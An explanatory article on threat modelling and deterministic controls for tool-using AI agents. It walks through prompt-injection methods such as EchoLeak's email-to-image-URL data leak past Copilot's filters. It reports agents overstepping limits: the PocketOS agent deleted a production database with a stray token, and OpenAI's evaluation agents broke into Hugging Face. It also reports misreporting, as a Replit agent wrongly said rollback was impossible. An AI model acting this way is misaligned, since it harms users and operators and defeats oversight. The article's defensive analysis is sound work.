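# Threat modelling and deterministic controls for AI agents that use tools

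## How agents use tools and how attackers reach them

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model only produces text, but the software lets it act by providing tools, which are functions such as searching a customer database or sending an email. When the model's output calls a tool, the software runs that tool and adds the result to the model's next input. Companies now use agents for coding, customer support, purchasing and email. Strangers write much of the text these agents read, and some write it to manipulate the agent. Prompt injection, a term coined in 2022, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

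Threat modelling means identifying what a system has to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers control and which controls protect against them. Applied to agents, it tends to leave some decisions to the model and move others into ordinary code, whose fixed rules apply however an email is worded. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency, announced guidance written with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

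### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same steps serve for an assistant that summarises support tickets:

1. The software assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the employee's request to summarise a certain ticket.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces text, in this case a request to call the ticket-reading tool with that ticket's number.
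3. The software runs the tool and appends the customer's words to the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, which either asks for another tool or writes its final answer.

An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times for one request. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence that came in with the ticket is still in the prompt fifty calls later, unless the software has condensed a long conversation to save space.

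To use a tool, the model writes a request and separate code carries it out, so the designer can add a check between those steps.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The input side of the loop has no such place. The developer's rules, the tool descriptions, the employee's request and the customer's complaint all reach the model as one stream of text. Codex gives items in that stream a role, which can be system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority. Developers train models to give text more or less authority based on role labels like these.

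Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how closely a model's internal activity follows the role labels on its input. They wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to identify each passage's label from that activity. They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. If the models had relied on the label alone, the probes would have given almost no chance that this text came from the user. Across four open models, the probes put that chance at 76 to 88 per cent, and the chance that the text came from a tool at no more than 20 per cent. The probe readings also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate was 2 per cent when the injected text scored lowest as user text and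 70 per cent when it scored highest.

The four models were mid-sized, at 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the probe readings may not hold for the largest commercial models. In another test by the same researchers, a plain injected command worked at most 2 per cent of the time on every model but one. Ye and colleagues attribute this to models having memorised familiar attacks, so an attacker who rephrases the command may still succeed.

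The US standards institute NIST (2025) also attributes the weakness to combining data and instructions in one channel, and it classifies attacks by who writes the injected instructions. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the agent will read on a user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket. This third party needs no account on the system, and the person harmed is often the user.

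### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem in SQL, a language many databases use for commands. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, a visitor who enters a fragment of SQL instead of a surname may be able to read or change the whole database. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. They send the database engine a command with a gap in it and send the visitor's text separately, and the engine treats that text as a value whatever it contains. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

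In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the resemblance between the two attacks misleads people. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, so data becomes an instruction, as in SQL injection. A database engine can handle commands and values separately, so a programmer can use parameterised queries to stop data from being run as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because inside it, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", the next fragment of text to predict. Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking the data for it, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

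David C says prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. He prefers to class it as a "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a privileged program into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He advises designers to assume that an attacker who reaches the model can use every tool the model can use, and to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

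### What an attacker can write

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) both sort attacks by where hostile material enters. Together with NIST's catalogue and the six agencies' guidance, they describe five main inputs to an agent at work.

| Input | Who can write it | What it can lead to |
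|---|---|---|
| User prompt | Anyone with access to the agent | Disclosure of hidden instructions; misuse of tools, for example to run the attacker's own database queries |
| Retrieved documents | Authors of web pages, emails, tickets or files in a search index | False summaries, suppressed sources, private mail forwarded to the attacker; a poisoned index can affect many later requests |
| Tool descriptions | Publishers of third-party tools, some under names close to trusted ones | Choice of the attacker's tool over an honest one; hostile text in the prompt before the user has typed anything |
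| Tool results | A hostile or compromised service, or a stranger whose text an honest service passes on | New instructions in the middle of a task, followed by unauthorised calls or leaks |
| Memory | An attacker whose earlier injection made the agent save a note | Altered goals in later sessions, long after the original text has gone |

The rows overlap, since many agents fetch their documents through a tool. Newcomers tend to miss tool descriptions, which look like configuration but which the model reads like any other text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. Bolin notes that servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside tools to models, may also change their list of tools during a conversation.

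How much harm these attacks can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) describes an attack on an agent whose permissions all looked modest. A company had set Jira, a program for tracking work, to import support tickets that the public filed through another service, Zendesk. An employee's agent could read the Jira tickets and comment on them. An attacker filed a ticket asking for login tokens to be posted as a comment, and the public could read the comments. The essay uses the programmer Simon Willison's list of the three things such an attack combines: private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these makes this kind of theft much harder.

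### The questions of a threat model

A team can work through the basic questions for the ticket assistant in an afternoon. They first list the assets an attacker might want to steal or damage: customer records, the keys the agent uses to log in to other services, the machines it runs on, and the agent's reliability. Next, they list possible attackers, including anyone who can open a ticket. Dehghantanha adds component suppliers, insiders, and anyone who takes over a service the agent relies on. The entry points are the five inputs in the table.

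A trust boundary is where something passes from a part of the system that an attacker may influence to a part that the operator relies on. The ticket assistant has one where the customer's text enters the prompt and another where the model's request is sent to a tool. Dehghantanha treats the model at the second boundary as an "untrusted code generator", but also lists its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) among the components whose compromise would undermine everything. These positions are compatible because an operator has to protect the weights from tampering and still check what the model produces when its weights are intact.

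When considering controls, it helps to split risk into likelihood, exposure and impact, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang do. Filters and careful prompts make a successful injection less likely, while removing a tool limits what a successful injection can do, however it is worded. Removing tools applies least privilege, an old rule that the computer scientist Jerome Saltzer formulated for operating systems. Under this rule, every program should run with only the permissions its job requires. The six agencies give the example of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. David C passes on a version for language models, in which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so an assistant reading a stranger's ticket would have only the stranger's privileges.

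The last task is to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. NIST suggests designing systems on the assumption that a model will produce malicious output once malicious people can reach it. David C concludes that a language model may be unsuitable if the business cannot accept the harm such output could still cause.

### Rules outside the model

The code between the model and its tools is the natural place for controls of this kind. A deterministic execution layer is ordinary code placed there that decides what runs by applying a policy, a fixed set of written rules that specify which actions are allowed, with which arguments and for whom. It gives the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances, which a model can't be guaranteed to do. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents for industrial maintenance, describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant defence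 pattern.

The strictest form of such a layer is a reference monitor, an idea from operating-system security. It must check every action, resist tampering by the program it checks, and be simple enough for someone to verify. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies this idea to agents. Its monitor is the only route between the model and the tools, and it runs as a separate process, out of the agent's reach. Its rules form a sequence of layers that engineers can test one at a time, and any layer can block a call.

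The word "every" is important in that definition. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up accounts. The software checks permissions at start-up and then reuses the result. An attacker who compromises a third-party scheduling component inherits those stale approvals, reaches account-management functions and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check at each call would have given the organisation a chance to refuse the attacker's requests.

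A monitor that inspects every tool call may still miss some actions. *Kairos* (2026) points out that monitors at this layer observe only what the agent declares, and *Tether* (2026) adds that existing monitors are designed for structured calls with a known meaning. Fixed rules work best for narrow tools. For example, a rule can compare the address in a send-email call with a list of permitted addresses. A coding agent's terminal tool, however, accepts any command, and it is hard to determine what a command will access or change.

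### One ticket, two designs

How much a monitor has to do depends on how many choices the designer leaves to the model. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which code written in advance determines the steps, from agents proper, in which the model directs its own steps and choice of tools. (The chip maker NVIDIA grades the range between them into autonomy levels.)

Built as a workflow, the ticket assistant is a short program that fetches the ticket, sends the text to a model that has no tools, and saves the reply in a summary field. A customer who hides instructions in the ticket can still corrupt the summary, perhaps badly enough to mislead the employee who reads it. But the customer cannot make the program look up another customer or send a message, because it has no step that does either. The designer should still display the summary as plain text, since NIST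 notes that attackers can use images in a model's formatted output to steal data.

If the assistant is built as a loop, the model chooses among tools for searching customer records, opening links and replying. It can follow up when a ticket mentions an earlier order or an attached log, cases which a workflow's developer would have had to foresee. But hidden instructions could also lead it to look up someone else's records and include them in a reply. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones where nobody can predict the number of steps. Summarising a ticket is well defined, so the loop probably adds too little to justify the exposure.

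*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a design that falls between the two. A planner fixes the steps before the agent reads anything untrusted: look up the user's account number, read an email, show a summary. The model also has a tool for fetching web pages, which the plan never uses. An attacker's email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the account number, and the model leaks the number by following it. In the repaired version, a monitor revokes the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email and blocks any later attempt to use it.

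Dongol proves a general form of this with a computer proof assistant. If the monitor responds to the first untrusted read by permanently withdrawing every tool an injection could call, then injection gives the attacker no leak that the same plan would not have had with a model that ignored the injection. The proof assumes that each injection is a single call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees messages but not their timing. It does not cover agents whose model chooses every call, such as the loop version of the ticket assistant. Withdrawing the tool does not hinder the summariser, because its plan did not need it. Under the same rule, a support assistant that has to answer the customer after reading the ticket would lose its reply tool and much of its usefulness. Dongol's criterion does not account for that loss, so even a monitor that refused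 every call would satisfy it.

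## Two failures: a data-leak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and a deleted production database

In January 2025 researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an employee's confidential data by sending that employee an email. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, and no attacker was involved. The same threat-modelling questions apply to both cases, but a control that would have stopped one might not have stopped the other.

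### EchoLeak: what Copilot could read and send

Copilot is the assistant built into Microsoft's Office programs. When an employee asks it a question, software searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the account of the team that found the flaw. The assets at risk were everything in the prompt: the conversation so far, the search results, and preloaded details such as the user's and employer's names.

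*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no account in the organisation and cannot query Copilot, but can send an email that passes the ordinary spam filter. The victim is an employee who occasionally asks Copilot to summarise recent mail or find information about a project.

The researchers called the flaw "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the message or follow a link. The victim did have to use Copilot, though accounts differ on this. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records of agent failures, Copilot retrieved the email during a session the user had started. Ravia's description of the search supports the registry's account, because in it the email stayed in the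 mailbox until someone asked a question that matched it.

Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. It could not send email, but displaying an answer gave it a way to send data out, one that nobody had listed as a tool. Its answers appeared in a web page, and a browser automatically fetches the images in a page by sending a request to whatever address the page gives. Whoever runs the server at that address can read the request, including any text in the address.

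### The boundaries the email crossed

Microsoft had put controls at three points along this path. The first was a classifier (a model trained to recognise injected instructions) that was meant to block hostile messages before they entered the prompt, but it failed to block this one. Ravia considers such detection inherently difficult because an injection can take any topic, tone or language, and good collections of real attacks are scarce. The second was a filter that removed links to outside sites as the answer entered the page, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link. The third was a rule that the browser could load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched content from other sites on request, so a request to an approved address could still reach the attacker's server.

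No boundary separated the stranger's email from the confidential files once both were in the prompt. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He compares it to an older software attack of the "confused deputy" kind that David C described.

Ravia defends the new term by comparing it to "stack overflow". Programmers already had a general name, "buffer overflow", for errors in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Naming the stack overflow as one kind helped them develop a specific defence, a marker value in memory that reveals the overflow before it does harm. This precedent is only partly encouraging, because ordinary code can check a marker value but nothing inside a prompt reliably shows which text the model is following. An equivalent defence would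 have to work in the code that assembles the prompt or displays the answer.

The flaw's public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores assume that an attacker needs no privileges and no action by the user. Much of the gap exists because only Microsoft rated the flaw as letting an attacker do harm beyond the component that contains it.

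### Repairs without known victims

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found further problems in May, and then finished the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited until 11 June to publish. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side", partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Ravia knew of no setting that customers' administrators could have used to prevent the attack in the meantime.

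No customer is known to have suffered harm. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, Aim knew of no victims, and CISA's entry in the public record, made three days after publication, lists exploitation as "none". *The Agent Incident Registry* therefore classes EchoLeak as demonstrated, not realised. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle, but their timeline also reports no attacks outside the research.

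Public accounts give few details of the repair. Reddy and Gujral report secondhand that Microsoft added ways to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers and began to strip some links and images from incoming mail. They also compare eight possible defences by reasoning, without experiments. They judge that strict limits on where the page could send requests would have stopped the automatic leak, but that labelling outside text in the prompt or restricting the format of answers would not have.

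The paper's text says that a rule excluding outside email from answers about internal matters defeats EchoLeak "by design", but its comparison table marks the same rule as insufficient. The text seems right if the rule has no exceptions, because the hostile email then never reaches the prompt. If users can turn outside email back on, the table may be more accurate.

A year later, researchers at the security firm Varonis found another leak in Copilot, which they named SearchLeak. According to The Next Web, it combined three flaws and needed one click from the victim. Microsoft lists it as fully mitigated in *CVE-2026-42824*. Gruss had told Goldman that the basic design flaw was using trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Closing one route for leaking data did not change that design, and Copilot still combined all three things on Willison's list.

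### PocketOS: a deletion nobody asked for

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* on 25 April 2026, a day after the deletion. He writes that the company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the software, when it found that a login credential did not match. It looked for another and found an API token, a string of characters that works as a key to an online service, in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send one request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, to delete a volume, a unit of disk storage. The volume held the production database, which paying customers were using. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

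The assets were the records of reservations, payments, customer profiles and vehicle assignments that car-rental firms needed to run their business. The inputs all came from PocketOS and its suppliers, and included the task, an error message, the files on the developer's machine and written safety rules. The most important input was a key that PocketOS had left in its own files, which a list of what outsiders can write would have missed.

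Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and he writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", able to do anything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that customers could limit a token to one workspace or one project. Crane's token had access to the whole account, the broadest level, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which level to pick.

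The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* partly reconciles them. Railway's narrowest token covered a single environment, such as staging or production, but allowed any action within it. A token limited to staging could not have accessed the production database, but a token created for changing domains in production could also have deleted production data.

### Written rules and the agent's "confession"

PocketOS had also relied on instructions. Crane had put safety rules in the project's configuration, and Cursor supplied its own. When he asked the agent to explain the deletion, it quoted the rules, admitted to breaking them and said it had guessed that only staging would be affected. Many news reports called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation, so the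 text is weak evidence of what went wrong.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes how an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database in July 2025, during a declared freeze on changes. The agent told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data.

The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted was also narrower than the headlines suggested. It forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user requested them. The agent sent the deletion to Railway as a web request, so a fixed rule that blocked a list of git commands would have missed it too.

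*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which examines AI losses as an insurer might, finds that no enforceable boundary kept the agent away from destructive authority. Such a boundary would have had to put production credentials, deletion functions and backups technically out of the agent's reach, or require independent approval. The paper also recommends keeping backups in a separate account or region, or in a form nobody can alter.

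Such a check would have been awkward to run in Cursor, because the agent sent its request with a general-purpose command and a monitor there would have had to work out what the command would do. But Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it instructions, received an explicit request to delete a particular volume. Crane therefore wants enforcement in the API and the token system, with a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself.

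Abdelwahab explains why Railway did not require confirmation. Automated deployment scripts rely on the API to carry out any authenticated request immediately, and the API handled the agent's request the same way. Requiring confirmation would interrupt those scripts, so Railway chose to delay deletions instead, which protects customers whether a person, a script or an agent sent the request.

| Control at Railway | On 24 April 2026 | After the incident |
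|---|---|---|
| Deleting a volume through the API | Immediate, with no undo | 48-hour delay, with undo |
| Deleting a volume through the dashboard | 48-hour delay, with undo | The same |
| Customer's backups of the volume | Apparently gone as soon as the volume was | Deletion delayed as well |
| Choice of token | Broadest access easy to select by accident | Design under review |

### Harm and recovery

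The rental firms that used PocketOS did suffer harm. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup, and he spent the day helping the firms reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote his post, which has drawn millions of readers, before the outcome was known. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway recovered the data on the Sunday. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, said the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. By then the disruption had lasted more than 30 hours, so most of that time was apparently spent establishing that recovery was possible.

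The recovered data came from "disaster backups" that Railway keeps off-site for all customers, whether or not they have set up their own backups. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* also describes a similar incident at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. An agent moving the organisation's systems deleted its production database and the automated snapshots. DataTalks.Club recovered the data a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally, so neither organisation recovered through its own backup plan.

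### Attack, error and an agent's own aims

Only EchoLeak needed an attacker, but in both failures software acted on a model's output without independently checking whether the action was legitimate. Copilot's filters examined how a link was written and where it pointed, but no component checked whether the address contained text from a confidential file. Railway's API checked that the token was valid, but not whether anyone at PocketOS had asked for the deletion.

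In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, a developer's account of building an assistant, Lambert (2026) writes that the trouble with prompt rules is that "the control and the actor live in the same location". His software holds every action that changes data until the user approves it. Lambert believes this sort of control would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but it would have done so only if the agent had no other route to Railway. The agent at PocketOS could run commands and had a working key.

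In a January 2026 request for comment, NIST distinguishes between the risk from hostile data and the risk that a model does harm without encountering any. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, further distinguishes mistakes from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI's evaluation agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The incident, which METR examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), showed that an agent's own aims are a third source of risk, alongside outside attack and error.

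An imperfect control is more useful against mistakes than against attacks. An attacker can keep sending variations of a hostile email until one gets past a filter that catches 99 of every 100. But a control that prevents 99 of every 100 mistaken deletions removes most of the harm, because nobody is searching for the case it misses. For this reason, the DeepMind paper says ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, should work well against mistakes. An agent with aims of its own may search for gaps as an attacker does.

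The same paper lists more capable models among its remedies for mistakes. Crane objects that PocketOS was already paying for what he considered the best model on sale. One deletion doesn't show how often such a model makes mistakes, and a better one may well make fewer. But PocketOS's database could survive only if the model never made this mistake.

The two cases also call for different controls. Dongol's monitor withdraws tools once an agent has read untrusted text, so it would not have been triggered at PocketOS, where the agent had read none. Railway's 48-hour delay makes a mistaken deletion reversible, but such a delay cannot recover a file that has reached a stranger's server, so a check against leaks has to run before the data leaves.

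## Standard threat catalogues applied to agents: OpenClaw and OpenAI's enterprise guide

A team writing its own list of threats could easily miss the image in an answer that the Copilot leak depended on, or the forgotten key in a file that the PocketOS deletion depended on. Published threat catalogues help a team look in more places. Three that recur in work on agents are STRIDE, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

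### What the catalogues list

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat, whose initials spell its name. An analyst first draws a data-flow diagram, which shows the parts of a system, the outsiders that interact with it and the data that passes between them. The analyst then checks each element of the diagram for all six kinds of threat. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, and the examples apply them to the ticket assistant.

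| Category | Meaning | Example in the ticket assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A customer writes a ticket in the support manager's name |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Hidden instructions make the agent alter a customer record |
| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | An employee blames the agent for a refund, and the logs cannot settle it |
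| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | A reply includes another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | A ticket sends the agent into an endless series of searches |
| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | A customer's text makes use of the employee's access |

STRIDE leaves the analyst to work out how each of these could happen. The term "elevation of privilege", for example, doesn't suggest that a sentence in a complaint could cause it. *ASTRIDE* (2025) argues that the method is poorly equipped for agents and adds threats specific to AI. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) attributes the weakness to STRIDE's assumption that systems behave deterministically, which leaves out attacks on a model's reasoning. It still sorts threats into STRIDE's six categories, because *MCP-38* (2026), a list of 38 threats to the Model Context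 Protocol, fits under them.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) compares STRIDE with an agent-specific threat catalogue in a study of AP2, a protocol that agents use to make payments. The researchers ran STRIDE-GPT, which automates STRIDE analysis, once on each of five ways of deploying the protocol. The runs produced 124 threat scenarios, all of which matched threats already in the agent catalogue. The agreement may be somewhat inflated, since both analyses used the same definitions and a language model judged the matches. Still, a team that already has a good agent-specific list probably gains little by adding an automated STRIDE run.

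MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS as a companion to ATT&CK, its catalogue of how intruders behave in computer networks. ATLAS groups attacks on AI systems by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at that stage, and lists techniques under each tactic. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in the November 2025 version. *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, reports that a project to extend ATLAS's coverage of agents and language models produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

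The training firm CyberDefenders states in its glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS* that published research or a documented incident supports every technique in ATLAS. An analyst who finds a technique there therefore knows that it has worked somewhere, but still has to find out whether it would work on the system at hand. Because ATLAS describes what attackers do, it is a poor guide to accidents like the PocketOS deletion.

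OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web applications, published its list of risks for AI agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names ten risks and cites an incident for six of them.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden text redirects the agent | EchoLeak |
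| ASI02 Tool misuse | A legitimate tool produces destructive results | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials take the agent beyond its intended scope | |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language ends up running code | AutoGPT |
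| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted notes change behaviour long afterwards | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps | |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve harm | |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent conceals things or acts on aims of its own | Replit |

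Real incidents can be hard to sort into this list. The PocketOS deletion could go under tool misuse, because a working deletion function destroyed the wrong thing, or under identity and privilege abuse, because the agent used a key from an unrelated file. Putting it under rogue agents, with the Replit deletion, assumes that the agent did more than make a mistake. *MCP-38* describes the same problem with tools that change their behaviour after a user has approved them, which fit several OWASP headings but none precisely. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the OWASP lists help teams design controls and tests, but that they give too little detail on how attacks appear and are hard to turn into controls.

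### OpenClaw's threat model

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands, read and write files, browse the web, send messages and keep notes between sessions. Users extend it with "skills" downloaded from a marketplace called ClawHub. The OpenClaw community maintains *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft that combines ATLAS with data-flow diagrams and adds details that a general catalogue has to omit.

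The draft marks five trust boundaries:

- Channel access, where the software checks who may message the agent.
- Session isolation, which keeps one person's conversation apart from another's.
- Tool execution, where commands run in a sandbox (a closed-off part of the machine) or need approval to run outside it.
- External content, meaning web pages, emails and automatic messages from other services.
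- The supply chain, where ClawHub scans the skills that people publish.

OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledge that unusual enough disguises can get past the marketplace's pattern scanner, and that no sandbox separates an installed skill from the agent's privileges.

OpenClaw's maintainers describe 22 threats, grouped by ATLAS tactic. For each, they record the matching ATLAS technique, a description, the attack route, the affected components, the current mitigations, the remaining risk and recommendations. The remaining risk is the most useful of these to someone deciding whether to run the software. The maintainers rate it as high for attacks that change the arguments of a tool call, such as the recipient of a message, because the defence relies on the user's judgement. They give the same rating to disguised commands that get past the list of approved ones.

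### Indirect prompt injection, field by field

The entry T-EXEC-002, in OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, covers indirect prompt injection. The attack arrives through malicious web addresses, poisoned emails or compromised webhooks, which are channels for automatic messages. The entry lists the affected components as the web-fetching tool, the email intake and other external data sources, so a developer can see which parts of the code bring in hostile text.

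OpenClaw's first mitigation is to wrap fetched text in markers that contain a random string, which makes it hard for an attacker to write a matching end marker and pass off the text after it as something else. It also converts look-alike characters and special control strings that could imitate a marker, and adds a security notice. Beyond these measures, OpenClaw relies on the model's own resistance to attack.

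The entry's evidence for that resistance comes from a neighbouring entry on direct injection, which reports results from a public attack contest in 2026. Attacks succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest scored attacks on concealment as well as execution, so the share that got the model to act may have been higher. According to the same entry, adaptive attackers, who design their attacks against the specific defence they face, still succeed more than 80 per cent of the time against state-of-the-art defences.

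The maintainers therefore write that the remaining risk depends on the model, and they call the wrapper "soft guidance" that an adaptive attacker can erode. They advise users to set tool limits and sandboxing according to the "blast radius" they accept, meaning the damage a successful attack could still do. They also recommend handling wrapped content in an execution context separate from the agent's main work.

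The main page rates the threat's likelihood and impact as high and gives it the second of three priority levels. It also places the threat at the start of a chain in which the agent fetches a poisoned page, follows the instructions in it and sends data to the attacker. Two of the planned fixes apply to this chain. The maintainers class one, a check on output before sensitive actions, as immediate, and the other, a list of permitted addresses for the web-fetching tool, as short-term. The summary of planned fixes omits the separate execution context, although the entry itself recommends it and it is the only one of the three changes that would keep hostile text away from the agent's main work.

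OpenClaw also rules out vulnerability reports that show a prompt injection but no way past one of its boundaries. This policy is consistent with David C's advice to designers, though it may look like a refusal to take responsibility for the problem.

### OpenAI's three measures

OpenClaw tells its users to decide how large a blast radius they will accept, which they can do only if they have some way of sizing it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security chiefs, offers three measures:

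- The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
- The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible once the security controls have done their work.
- The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

The PocketOS case shows how reachable surface and blast radius differ. The token put the production database within the agent's reachable surface, and the blast radius, or maximum completed effect, was the deletion of that database and its backups. Railway later added a 48-hour delay, which reduced the blast radius without changing the reachable surface.

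Approval steps give less protection to data that an agent only reads. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person has to approve each reply, the agent cannot send one on its own. But it has already read the sensitive records by then, and their contents may leak through another permitted route, as data could in Copilot through an image URL. OpenAI therefore advises companies to limit both what the agent reads and what it can send.

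The guide's central instruction is to trace the path from low-trust input to a consequential action and find the independent boundary that limits the effect. A boundary is independent if it holds even when the model is mistaken or manipulated, so a line in the prompt does not count. OpenAI wants these boundaries as close as possible to the effect they limit. For example, a payment system should enforce the payment threshold, and a code repository should block unsafe changes. Crane had asked the same of Railway's API. OpenAI also tells teams to test each boundary by hiding harmful instructions in otherwise useful text and checking what happens at the affected system.

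OpenAI published the guide in August 2026, a month after its evaluation agents broke into Hugging Face. The guide reports no measurements of how well its advice works.

### An invoice and a parser bug

OpenAI describes how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would each handle the same invoice. The employee compares it with the purchase order and the vendor's record, notices anything unusual and decides whether to pay or ask someone. The program applies fixed checks, quickly and in the same way every time, and stops if the invoice falls outside them. The agent reads the invoice and the related correspondence, chooses among its tools and adapts when information is missing.

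All three can handle an approved invoice. They differ when the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would delay invoice processing. The employee recognises that renewing is a new commitment and passes the decision to someone with the authority to make it. The program stops because no rule covers renewals. The agent may reason that renewing would help it finish its task, and try to pay. If the vendor is approved and the amount is under the limit, checks on the vendor and amount would let the payment through. But the renewal is a contract with legal consequences, and nobody asked the agent to sign it.

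Fixed rules have the advantage here that the program refuses anything its developers did not foresee. But a rule about vendors and amounts checks only the payment, not whether it belongs to the task. A company can partly check this in code by requiring every payment to match an approved invoice. That would block the renewal, but it would also block a renewal the company badly needed without an approved invoice.

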